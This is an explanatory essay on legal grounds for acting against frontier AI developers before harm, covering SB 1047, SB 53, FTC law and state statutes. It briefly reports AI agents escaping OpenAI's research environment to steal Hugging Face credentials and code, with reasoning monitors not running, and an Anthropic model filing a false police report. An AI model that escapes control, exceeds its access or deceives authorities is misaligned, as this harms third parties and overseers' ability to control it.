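# Acting Against AI Developers Before Harm Occurs: Broken Commitments and Predicted Danger as Grounds

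## Two grounds for acting before harm

Pre-harm action against an AI developer is any official step that a court, regulator, government department or state attorney general takes to prevent harm that has not yet occurred. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Authorities justify such action by arguing either that the developer broke a safety commitment or that its models are likely to cause harm, whatever it promised.

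The steps vary widely in how heavily they burden the developer. The mildest is an information demand, which orders the developer to hand over documents or answer questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in September 2026, about two months before he sued the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A fine takes money but leaves the model running. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it can be narrow enough to require only a skipped test or broad enough to halt a product. A suspension temporarily takes a model out of use. The harshest step is refusal of approval, which exists only under licensing, where the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. The ranking is rough, since a long suspension of a company's main product may hurt it more than a refusal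 to approve a minor one.

### Breach and predicted danger

A breach is a developer's failure to keep a commitment it made. Suppose a company promises in writing to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases one untested. An authority that objects must show what the company promised and what it did. It does not have to show that the untested model is dangerous, and the model may well be harmless.

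Predicted danger is future harm that somebody infers from tests, incidents or forecasts. Suppose a company kept all its promises, ran its tests and found that its model can break into the control software of a power station. Nobody has used the model for that. An authority that wants it withdrawn has to estimate who will get hold of this ability, what they will do with it and how well the safeguards will hold. No document can settle these questions because they are about the future.

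Critics call predicted danger "speculative". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the word fairly narrowly, for scenarios such as an AI that ruins the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. The argument for such scenarios rests on assumptions that research has yet to confirm or refute. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) objects that such speculation gets in the way of regulating the harms AI already causes. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, denies that anyone can separate out a class of speculative risks and then give it low priority.

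The label covers very different cases. In the power station example, the ability has been measured and only its use is in doubt, while in other scenarios the ability itself is a guess. The word "hypothetical", popular in 2024, is similarly loose. The Nation (2024) distinguished people who think severe AI risks are impossible, like time travel, from the larger number who give them a probability, such as one in ten over ten years. Only the first view would be a reason to do nothing.

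An incident with limited damage has features of both grounds. In July 2026, AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, escaped from OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The attack happened, so nobody can dismiss it as speculation. But officials worry most about a larger attack that has not happened, and the size of that risk is still an estimate. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads both grounds, alleging that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and that it was testing models it knew to be dangerous.

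### Kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in how firmly they bind, and voluntary pledges bind least. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish plans for managing severe risks (Anthropic, 2024). Such a plan, called a safety framework, describes how a developer tests for severe risks and what safeguards follow from the results. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most such efforts were still voluntary.

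A signed undertaking binds a developer more firmly than a published framework. The developer gives it to an authority, often to end an investigation, and the authority can usually enforce it without proving the original complaint. A legal duty is firmer still, and a legislature can create one by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as California did in a 2025 law, SB 53.

Most frameworks take an if-then form. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, and says which safeguards it will add if a model reaches it. It then tests what each new generation of models can do, using capability evaluations. If the results cross the threshold, the safeguards must be in place before the work goes further. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 on even weaker evidence than a crossed threshold, because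 the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

An if-then commitment ties the two grounds together, because the "if" half concerns danger and the "then" half is a promise. A developer clearly breaches it by finding that the threshold has been crossed and skipping the safeguard. But if the developer's tests are too weak to detect the crossing, it may have kept its promise while the public faces the same danger, and an authority that can act only on breach can do little. Breach can also be hard to establish. When Anthropic first applied its own policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities, by its own account, even though its chief executive had helped draft the text over several months.

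### The dispute over SB 1047

The choice between the two grounds became a political fight in California in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to a chronology by Bustamante. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and, in later drafts, cost over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks on infrastructure.

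An early draft of the bill, the March text, required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). If the developer concluded that it could, it had to certify that conclusion under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it could still train the model under safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

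The attorney general could enforce all this in court. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), he could seek an injunction, a full shutdown or deletion of the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines required neither, and could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The committee thought this modest. It quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that rules that depend on concrete harm occurring first will almost certainly come too late.

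In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic agreed that catastrophic risks were real and that the market gave developers too little reason to manage them. But it objected to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state would fine companies whose plans failed to meet its standards. Anthropic argued that the field was so young that nobody yet knew how to write such standards. Officials might well be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, it said, and their rules could lock the industry into poor practice.

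Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety plan but could decide its content. If defects in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that companies know their own models best and that the prospect of paying damages would make them use that knowledge. (Whether liability can deter a disaster that costs more than the company owns is a separate problem in economics.) The proposal allowed action before harm only for failure to publish or implement a plan, materially false statements about one, or imminent catastrophic risk. It therefore accepted breach as a ground but limited predicted danger to emergencies.

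Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), told Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. She added that the standardized tests developers would need to comply did not exist, and that companies would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Eight industry and policy groups went further on the first point in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the harms "entirely theoretical" and urging the state to punish misuse and leave development alone. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that national security risks belong to the federal government, according to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024).

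Supporters replied that the risks were realistic, though their timing was uncertain. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called them "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and precautions. They stressed that the bill demanded little. Companies would not need a license or permission before training, and would do the required risk assessments themselves. They argued that voluntary promises could not replace the bill because developers have huge incentives to cut corners.

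Each side had better arguments than its best-known one. Opponents of the bill said that no model had yet caused mass casualties. That was true in 2024, but it is little evidence about the next generation of models, which the bill addressed. The professors replied that companies should not mind the rules if the risks are science fiction, but companies would have to pay to comply even if the danger did not exist. Lofgren's point about tests was harder to answer, but it applies mainly to predicted danger. A state does not need a mature science of evaluation to find out whether a company ran the tests it had promised.

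Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of its sponsors, described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that no critical harm would follow. Developers could be fined for unsafe practices only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* interpreted this to mean that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

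That reading went too far, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final text, puts injunctions in a separate clause without the condition of harm or imminent threat. The amendments had roughly swapped the limits on fines and injunctions, making early fines harder to get and early injunctions easier, although a judge would still have looked for a threat of irreparable injury under California's ordinary rules. The final text also kept both grounds for acting before harm. A developer had to carry out its safety protocol as written, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it had fully followed the protocol.

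On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote again, this time to Governor Gavin Newsom. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still worried that the power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred could allow overreach, and it was also concerned about the state's new role in setting rules for auditors. It asked for regulation that could adapt quickly, and guessed that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

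The legislature passed the bill at the end of August and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, when a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence of where capabilities were heading. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto left the public with industry promises that "are not enforceable".

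Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts for the analysis he had found missing. The next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. It became law exactly a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, for example. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early draft of SB 53 in 2025 only required them to disclose whether they had kept that ability.

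SB 1047 never took effect, so no court had to decide what its terms meant, and every later power to act early raises the same three questions. The first is whether an authority must prove that a developer departed from its own written commitments or that a model is too dangerous to use. The second is who decides, which could be a judge, an agency, an outside auditor, or the developer in its own assessment. The third is how sure they must be, since "reasonable assurance", "unreasonable risk" and "imminent threat" set different standards.

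## When a broken safety promise is illegal deception

No federal statute specifically requires American AI developers to keep their voluntary safety pledges, but breaking one can be illegal under general consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC could challenge a broken pledge as deceptive, but it would have to challenge predicted danger as unfair, which requires very different proof.

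### How a promise becomes enforceable

In a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

Suppose a developer states on its website that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has seen. The statement is a representation, just as an advertisement or a salesperson's remark would be. To decide whether it is likely to mislead, the FTC compares what a reasonable customer would take it to mean with what the company did. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. A claim can be misleading even if only a significant minority of reasonable customers would be misled. Materiality is often the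 easiest step, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to buyers, though the company may offer evidence to the contrary.

A broken safety promise can be illegal deception even if nobody has suffered harm from the product. The FTC reasons that if a fact matters to customers' choices, some of them would have chosen differently had they known the truth, and that this lost choice is itself an injury. It therefore calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". A driver who pays extra for brakes that the car lacks has lost something on the day of purchase, even if the car never crashes. A course outline published by NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers, states that the FTC need not prove actual injury to consumers.

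Although deception is relatively easy to prove, a developer that breaks a safety promise for the first time will usually face an order about its future conduct and no fine. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018), the FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to stop. It can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction. The company can generally be fined only if it disobeys a final order or knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule. The statute sets the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $41,484 by 2018, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation.

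### The test for unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise. The same section of the Code sets three conditions for unfairness: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because the section covers practices "likely to cause" injury, the FTC can act before harm happens.

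Congress wrote these conditions to restrain the agency. In 1978 the FTC tried to use its power over unfair practices to ban all advertising directed at children, partly on the ground that such advertising was immoral. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. In 1980 the FTC retreated to a narrower test based on injury, and Congress put that test into the statute in 1994. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous to release must therefore show more than recklessness. The condition about benefits may be the hardest to meet, since a general-purpose model that could help a few attackers also helps many ordinary users.

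### The D-Link ruling

A case about home routers shows how much the results of the two tests can differ on the same facts. D-Link Systems sold routers and internet-connected cameras that it advertised as having, among other things, "the best possible encryption". The FTC sued in 2017, alleging that the devices had well-known flaws that would let strangers in, such as login credentials written permanently into the software. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2017), a law firm's newsletter, the FTC brought five counts of deception and one of unfairness. D-Link asked the court to dismiss them all. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would be a violation.

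In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss*, Judge James Donato let three of the FTC's deception counts against D-Link (II, III and VI) go ahead. For Count II, the FTC had identified D-Link's statements about its security policies, dated them between December 2013 and September 2015, and explained why security flaws made them false. Counts III and VI also specified what the statements said and the years they were made. Donato held that a claim about misleading customers must be pleaded in as much detail as a fraud claim. He rejected the FTC's argument that it did not need such detail because deception under Section 5 requires no proof of intent, reliance or injury.

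Counts IV and V, which also alleged deception, failed to meet that requirement. They concerned camera promotions and the on-screen menus of routers. Most of the materials carried no date. The one dated brochure had the word "SECURITY" in a corner, but it advertised a home security camera, and Donato did not think a reasonable buyer would take the word as a claim about protection from hackers.

Count I, the unfairness count, failed instead because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had leaked or whose camera a stranger had accessed. It relied on what attackers "could" do, which Donato called "a mere possibility of injury at best". He found the lack of facts more striking because the flaws had existed since 2011 and the FTC said it had investigated thoroughly. He dismissed Counts I, IV and V but allowed the FTC to amend them.

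Donato wanted facts that made injury likely, but the FTC had only described the flaws. He did not rule that unfairness requires a past victim. He wrote that if the FTC had tied the unfairness count to D-Link's advertising, buying a device less secure than advertised would probably have come close to a substantial injury, once added up over many buyers. On that view, a broken promise can supply the harm that is missing when a claim alleges only danger.

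The ruling has limited authority. One trial judge issued it before hearing any evidence, and the case ended in a settlement with no finding of liability, according to *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems* by the Cause of Action Institute, which represented D-Link. Parts of the ruling would help the FTC against an AI developer. Donato rejected D-Link's arguments that the agency has no authority over data security and that it must publish standards before it enforces any. He thought waiting for rules would be impractical in a new and fast-moving field.

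### LabMD and the problem of vague orders

Winning an unfairness case does not guarantee a usable remedy, as the FTC learned from its case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. Against company policy, a billing manager's computer had LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos. Between July 2007 and May 2008, the program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people to anyone on a network with millions of users. Tjoflat (2018) wrote the appeals court's opinion in the case, *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*.

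An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint for lack of proof that the lapse had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners reversed him in 2016. They held that the leak itself had invaded people's privacy and that the mere exposure of the file was likely to cause further injury. They ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with an outside assessment every two years for twenty years.

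The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's conduct was unfair, but still struck down the FTC's order. Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's security program lacked some measure. One expert would testify that a reasonable program needs that measure, another would disagree, and the judge would have no basis in the order for deciding who was right. If the judge added the measure, the FTC could come back for another, and then another, until the court was running the company. An order that carries heavy fines has to name the act it forbids. The court indicated that a narrow command, such as preventing staff from installing unauthorized software, might have been upheld.

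An order telling an AI developer to run a reasonable safety program would have the same defect, and probably a worse one, since experts agree even less about AI safety than about data security. An order not to release a model without the tests listed in the company's own framework would be much less likely to have this problem. If the developer's written commitments are detailed, the court can take much of the order's wording from them.

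In an earlier ruling in the same case, which put the order on hold in 2016, the appeals court refused to read "likely" as covering "something that has a low likelihood", as quoted in WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*. This matters for predicted danger because experts give many of the worst AI scenarios a low probability. A one percent chance of mass casualties would justify great caution in most fields, but on this reading it is not "likely" injury, however large the damage. Unfairness claims are therefore far better suited to frequent, moderate harm than to rare catastrophe.

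### Three kinds of statement by developers

None of these cases involved an AI developer's safety framework, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. The easiest statement to enforce is a specific promise, such as "we will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it". It is express, anyone with access to the records can check it, and a reader would take it as a fact about how the company works. If the company starts selling an untested model while the promise is still on its website, the promise misdescribes that model.

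The developer's best defense is that a promise about the future is not false if the company meant to keep it when making it. The FTC counts failure to perform promised services and failure to honor warranties as deceptive practices. But in those cases the company owed the service to a customer who had paid for it, whereas in a safety framework the company promises nothing to any particular buyer. The FTC would do better to argue that the published framework misdescribes the company's current practice.

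Even when a promise is specific, a breach can be hard to prove. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will review the document at least once a year and potentially update it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that the text had not changed for 17 months and still described the old company structure. That looks like neglect, but it does not prove a breach, because OpenAI could have reviewed the document and decided not to change it. Only the company's internal records would show whether a review took place.

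"Safety is our priority" is at the other extreme. The FTC generally does not pursue honest opinions or puffery, which is exaggerated praise that ordinary customers do not take seriously. An opinion can still be deceptive if the speaker does not hold it or if people reasonably infer a factual claim from it. Internal messages in which executives overruled their safety staff to meet a launch date might show that they did not believe the slogan. The FTC judges the overall impression, so a slogan printed above a list of tests may read as a claim that the company runs them.

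Much of what developers publish is more specific than a slogan but less definite than a promise. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally. OpenAI later admitted that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. Calling monitoring important is not quite the same as saying it is always on. A court would need the exact words and their context to decide whether a reasonable customer would have noticed the difference.

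If a developer edits its safety promise, whether it has deceived customers depends on when it made the change. If it removes the promise before releasing the untested model, the new text doesn't mislead new customers. Editing the page after the release doesn't undo the original breach. The law is less clear about a subscriber who joined because of the old promise and never heard of the change. The FTC could call the company's silence a misleading omission, since the company created the belief and let it persist. That argument is stronger if the company made the edit quietly than if it announced it. A clause reserving the right to change the policy helps the company only if customers would notice and understand it. The FTC holds that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and Donato gave little weight to a disclaimer that left D-Link's customers to judge its security information for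 themselves.

### Whether safety matters to a chatbot customer

A developer could try to rebut the presumption of materiality by arguing that a person who wants help with emails may not care whether it tested its model for biological weapons risks, since the test protects strangers and doesn't improve the emails. The FTC would answer that it takes consumers' preferences as they are, without asking whether they are objectively justified. The law therefore protects a customer who simply prefers to buy from a careful company.

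If the presumption failed, the FTC would need evidence that the promise was likely to affect consumers' choices, such as a reliable survey or a higher price for the product with the claimed feature. Opinion polls would be only partial evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited one in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important that the government keep it under human control. People who hold those views might still not switch chatbots because a developer skipped a test.

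The case is stronger for businesses that let AI agents work inside their own systems, because a developer's claim that it can contain its agents bears on the safety of the customer's own network. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. That standard could also weaken the case, since a corporate security team can be expected to read a framework's exceptions as well as its headline. Legislators and journalists also read these documents, perhaps more closely than customers do. If a framework misleads only them, no consumer's choice has changed, and deception under Section 5 is a poor fit.

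### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026, after several incidents in which their agents entered other organizations' systems. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency did not say whether it had found any violation. The legal basis for the investigation is the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices.

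On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and which the agency can issue without first accusing anyone. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The list suggests that the FTC has not ruled out either deception or unfairness. It could use the marketing materials to establish what the companies claimed, which matters for deception, and the records of incidents and safeguards to judge whether they took reasonable precautions, which matters more for unfairness.

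The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyze incidents, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).

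OpenAI said that safety remained a priority and that it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic did not answer one news outlet's questions about the subpoenas, but it warned investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

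The incidents give the FTC actual events to point to, which it lacked against D-Link. OpenAI's agents stole credentials from Hugging Face and copied some of its private code, and an Anthropic model sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. But the direct victims were a company and public bodies, and an unfairness case needs substantial injury to consumers. The FTC would have to show how the incidents hurt ordinary people or were likely to.

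FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems were following instructions and not acting on their own. If he is right, the FTC can treat the incidents as the companies' own conduct, which Section 5 governs.

The FTC may take a long time to act. Claims Journal (2025) reported in September that the agency had been examining since 2023 whether ChatGPT violated consumer protection law. LabMD's file leaked in 2007 and 2008, the FTC filed its complaint in 2013, and the courts threw out the agency's order in 2018. An AI developer would replace its models many times in the five years between the complaint and that ruling.

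### OpenAI's signed undertaking to California

A signed undertaking avoids many of these difficulties, because the authority that receives it can enforce the text without having to find a misled customer. OpenAI gave one in October 2025, when it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have objected because he supervises charitable assets in the state. He agreed not to object in return for the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

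Most of the safety terms specify who makes decisions and what they may consider. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The corporation's safety measures effectively require approval from a safety and security committee of the nonprofit. The committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on the board, and OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. OpenAI also agreed to keep taking measures to reduce risks "to teens and others", publish yearly reports on its mission and make senior staff available to the attorney general every quarter.

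Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fines, so the attorney general would presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. He also has some leverage outside the memorandum, because his agreement not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his other rights.

Some terms would be far easier to enforce than others. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who, like the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, imposed a similar condition, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named anyone by September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Missing the deadline would be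 a clear breach. The attorney general would have a harder time showing that directors had let profit influence a safety decision, because that would require evidence of what they considered, and directors rarely write down an improper motive. The promise to reduce risks to teens and others is so open-ended that a judge might have the same trouble with it as the appeals court had with LabMD's "reasonably designed" program.

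Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported unanswered questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent of the company it controls. All of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter sit on both boards, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee safety. Still, there is evidence that the committee does some work. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no resistance. Nobody outside the company knows which models or what worried the committee.

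### Silence and the limits of correction

Neither route applies to a developer that promises nothing. Under the FTC's policy, omitting a fact is deceptive only when it makes something else misleading, such as a claim the company has made or the basic assumption that a product is fit for its purpose. A chatbot that writes good emails is fit for that purpose whether or not anyone has tested it for dangerous knowledge. A developer that never mentions such tests can skip them without deceiving its customers, although it may still face an unfairness claim if the FTC can prove likely injury. A company that says more about safety therefore takes on more legal risk, which may tempt developers to promise less.

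Even a successful deception case may not change the model. A developer ordered to stop misrepresenting its tests can either run the tests or delete the claim that it runs them, and deleting the claim is cheaper. Customers would then have accurate information, and some might leave, but most of the people the tests were meant to protect are not customers and would be no safer. A signed undertaking is better in this respect because the developer cannot withdraw its promise without the authority's consent. However, it covers only what the developer agreed to, and California obtained OpenAI's agreement because the company needed something from the state.

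## Laws that require developers to follow their own safety plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This closes a gap in consumer law, which does not reach a developer that promises nothing. The state can fine a developer for breaching its framework even if no customer ever read it. The legislature let each developer decide which tests to run and which safeguards are good enough, and the law makes those decisions binding, much as Anthropic had proposed during the debate over SB 1047.

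The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

### Who must publish what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold measures the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to danger. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones must write a safety framework, and the penalty clause covers only large ones. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train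 a very powerful model without writing a safety framework.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model may pose a catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for independent testing of a model's abilities only if the company thinks a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". This provision probably satisfies the law because it describes an approach.

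These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
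- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A hundred separate frauds of $20 million each would not qualify, because no single incident is large enough. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value.

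OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold, concentrating on "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A plan built around that threshold might leave out an attack that would kill 200 people, which SB 53 counts as catastrophic. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also addresses lesser harms, but the duty to comply covers only what is in the framework.

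Besides the framework, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

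The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the FTC, the state does not have to show that the statement mattered to a customer's choice.

### Penalties and evidence

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. Only the attorney general can sue. A breach is not a crime, and the law does not expressly let the attorney general ask a court to make a developer withdraw a model or run a test it skipped. The law leaves his powers under other laws intact, so he would have to seek an injunction under one of those.

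The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue cut-off. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines by tying them to a model's development cost.

SB 53 creates no inspections and relies heavily on employees to tell the attorney general about breaches. A developer may not punish employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general that it broke the law. If such an employee is dismissed and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

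### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of this design, but their laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with California's definitions almost word for word.

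New York goes further in some places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write rules, including extra reporting requirements. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement lists only owners, addresses and contacts, and the office cannot reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement resembles licensing only a little.

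Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and where it materially deviated. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

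An outside auditor would compare a company's plan with what the company did, which would help detect violations. Audits would do much less about a weak plan, because an auditor who thought a company's capability threshold was recklessly high would have no duty to report it as a violation. Illinois has also postponed both the audits and the duty to have a framework until 2028.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
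|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue over a broken framework | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

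Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few large developers could afford to stay out of all three. But Congress is considering bills that could replace such laws.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

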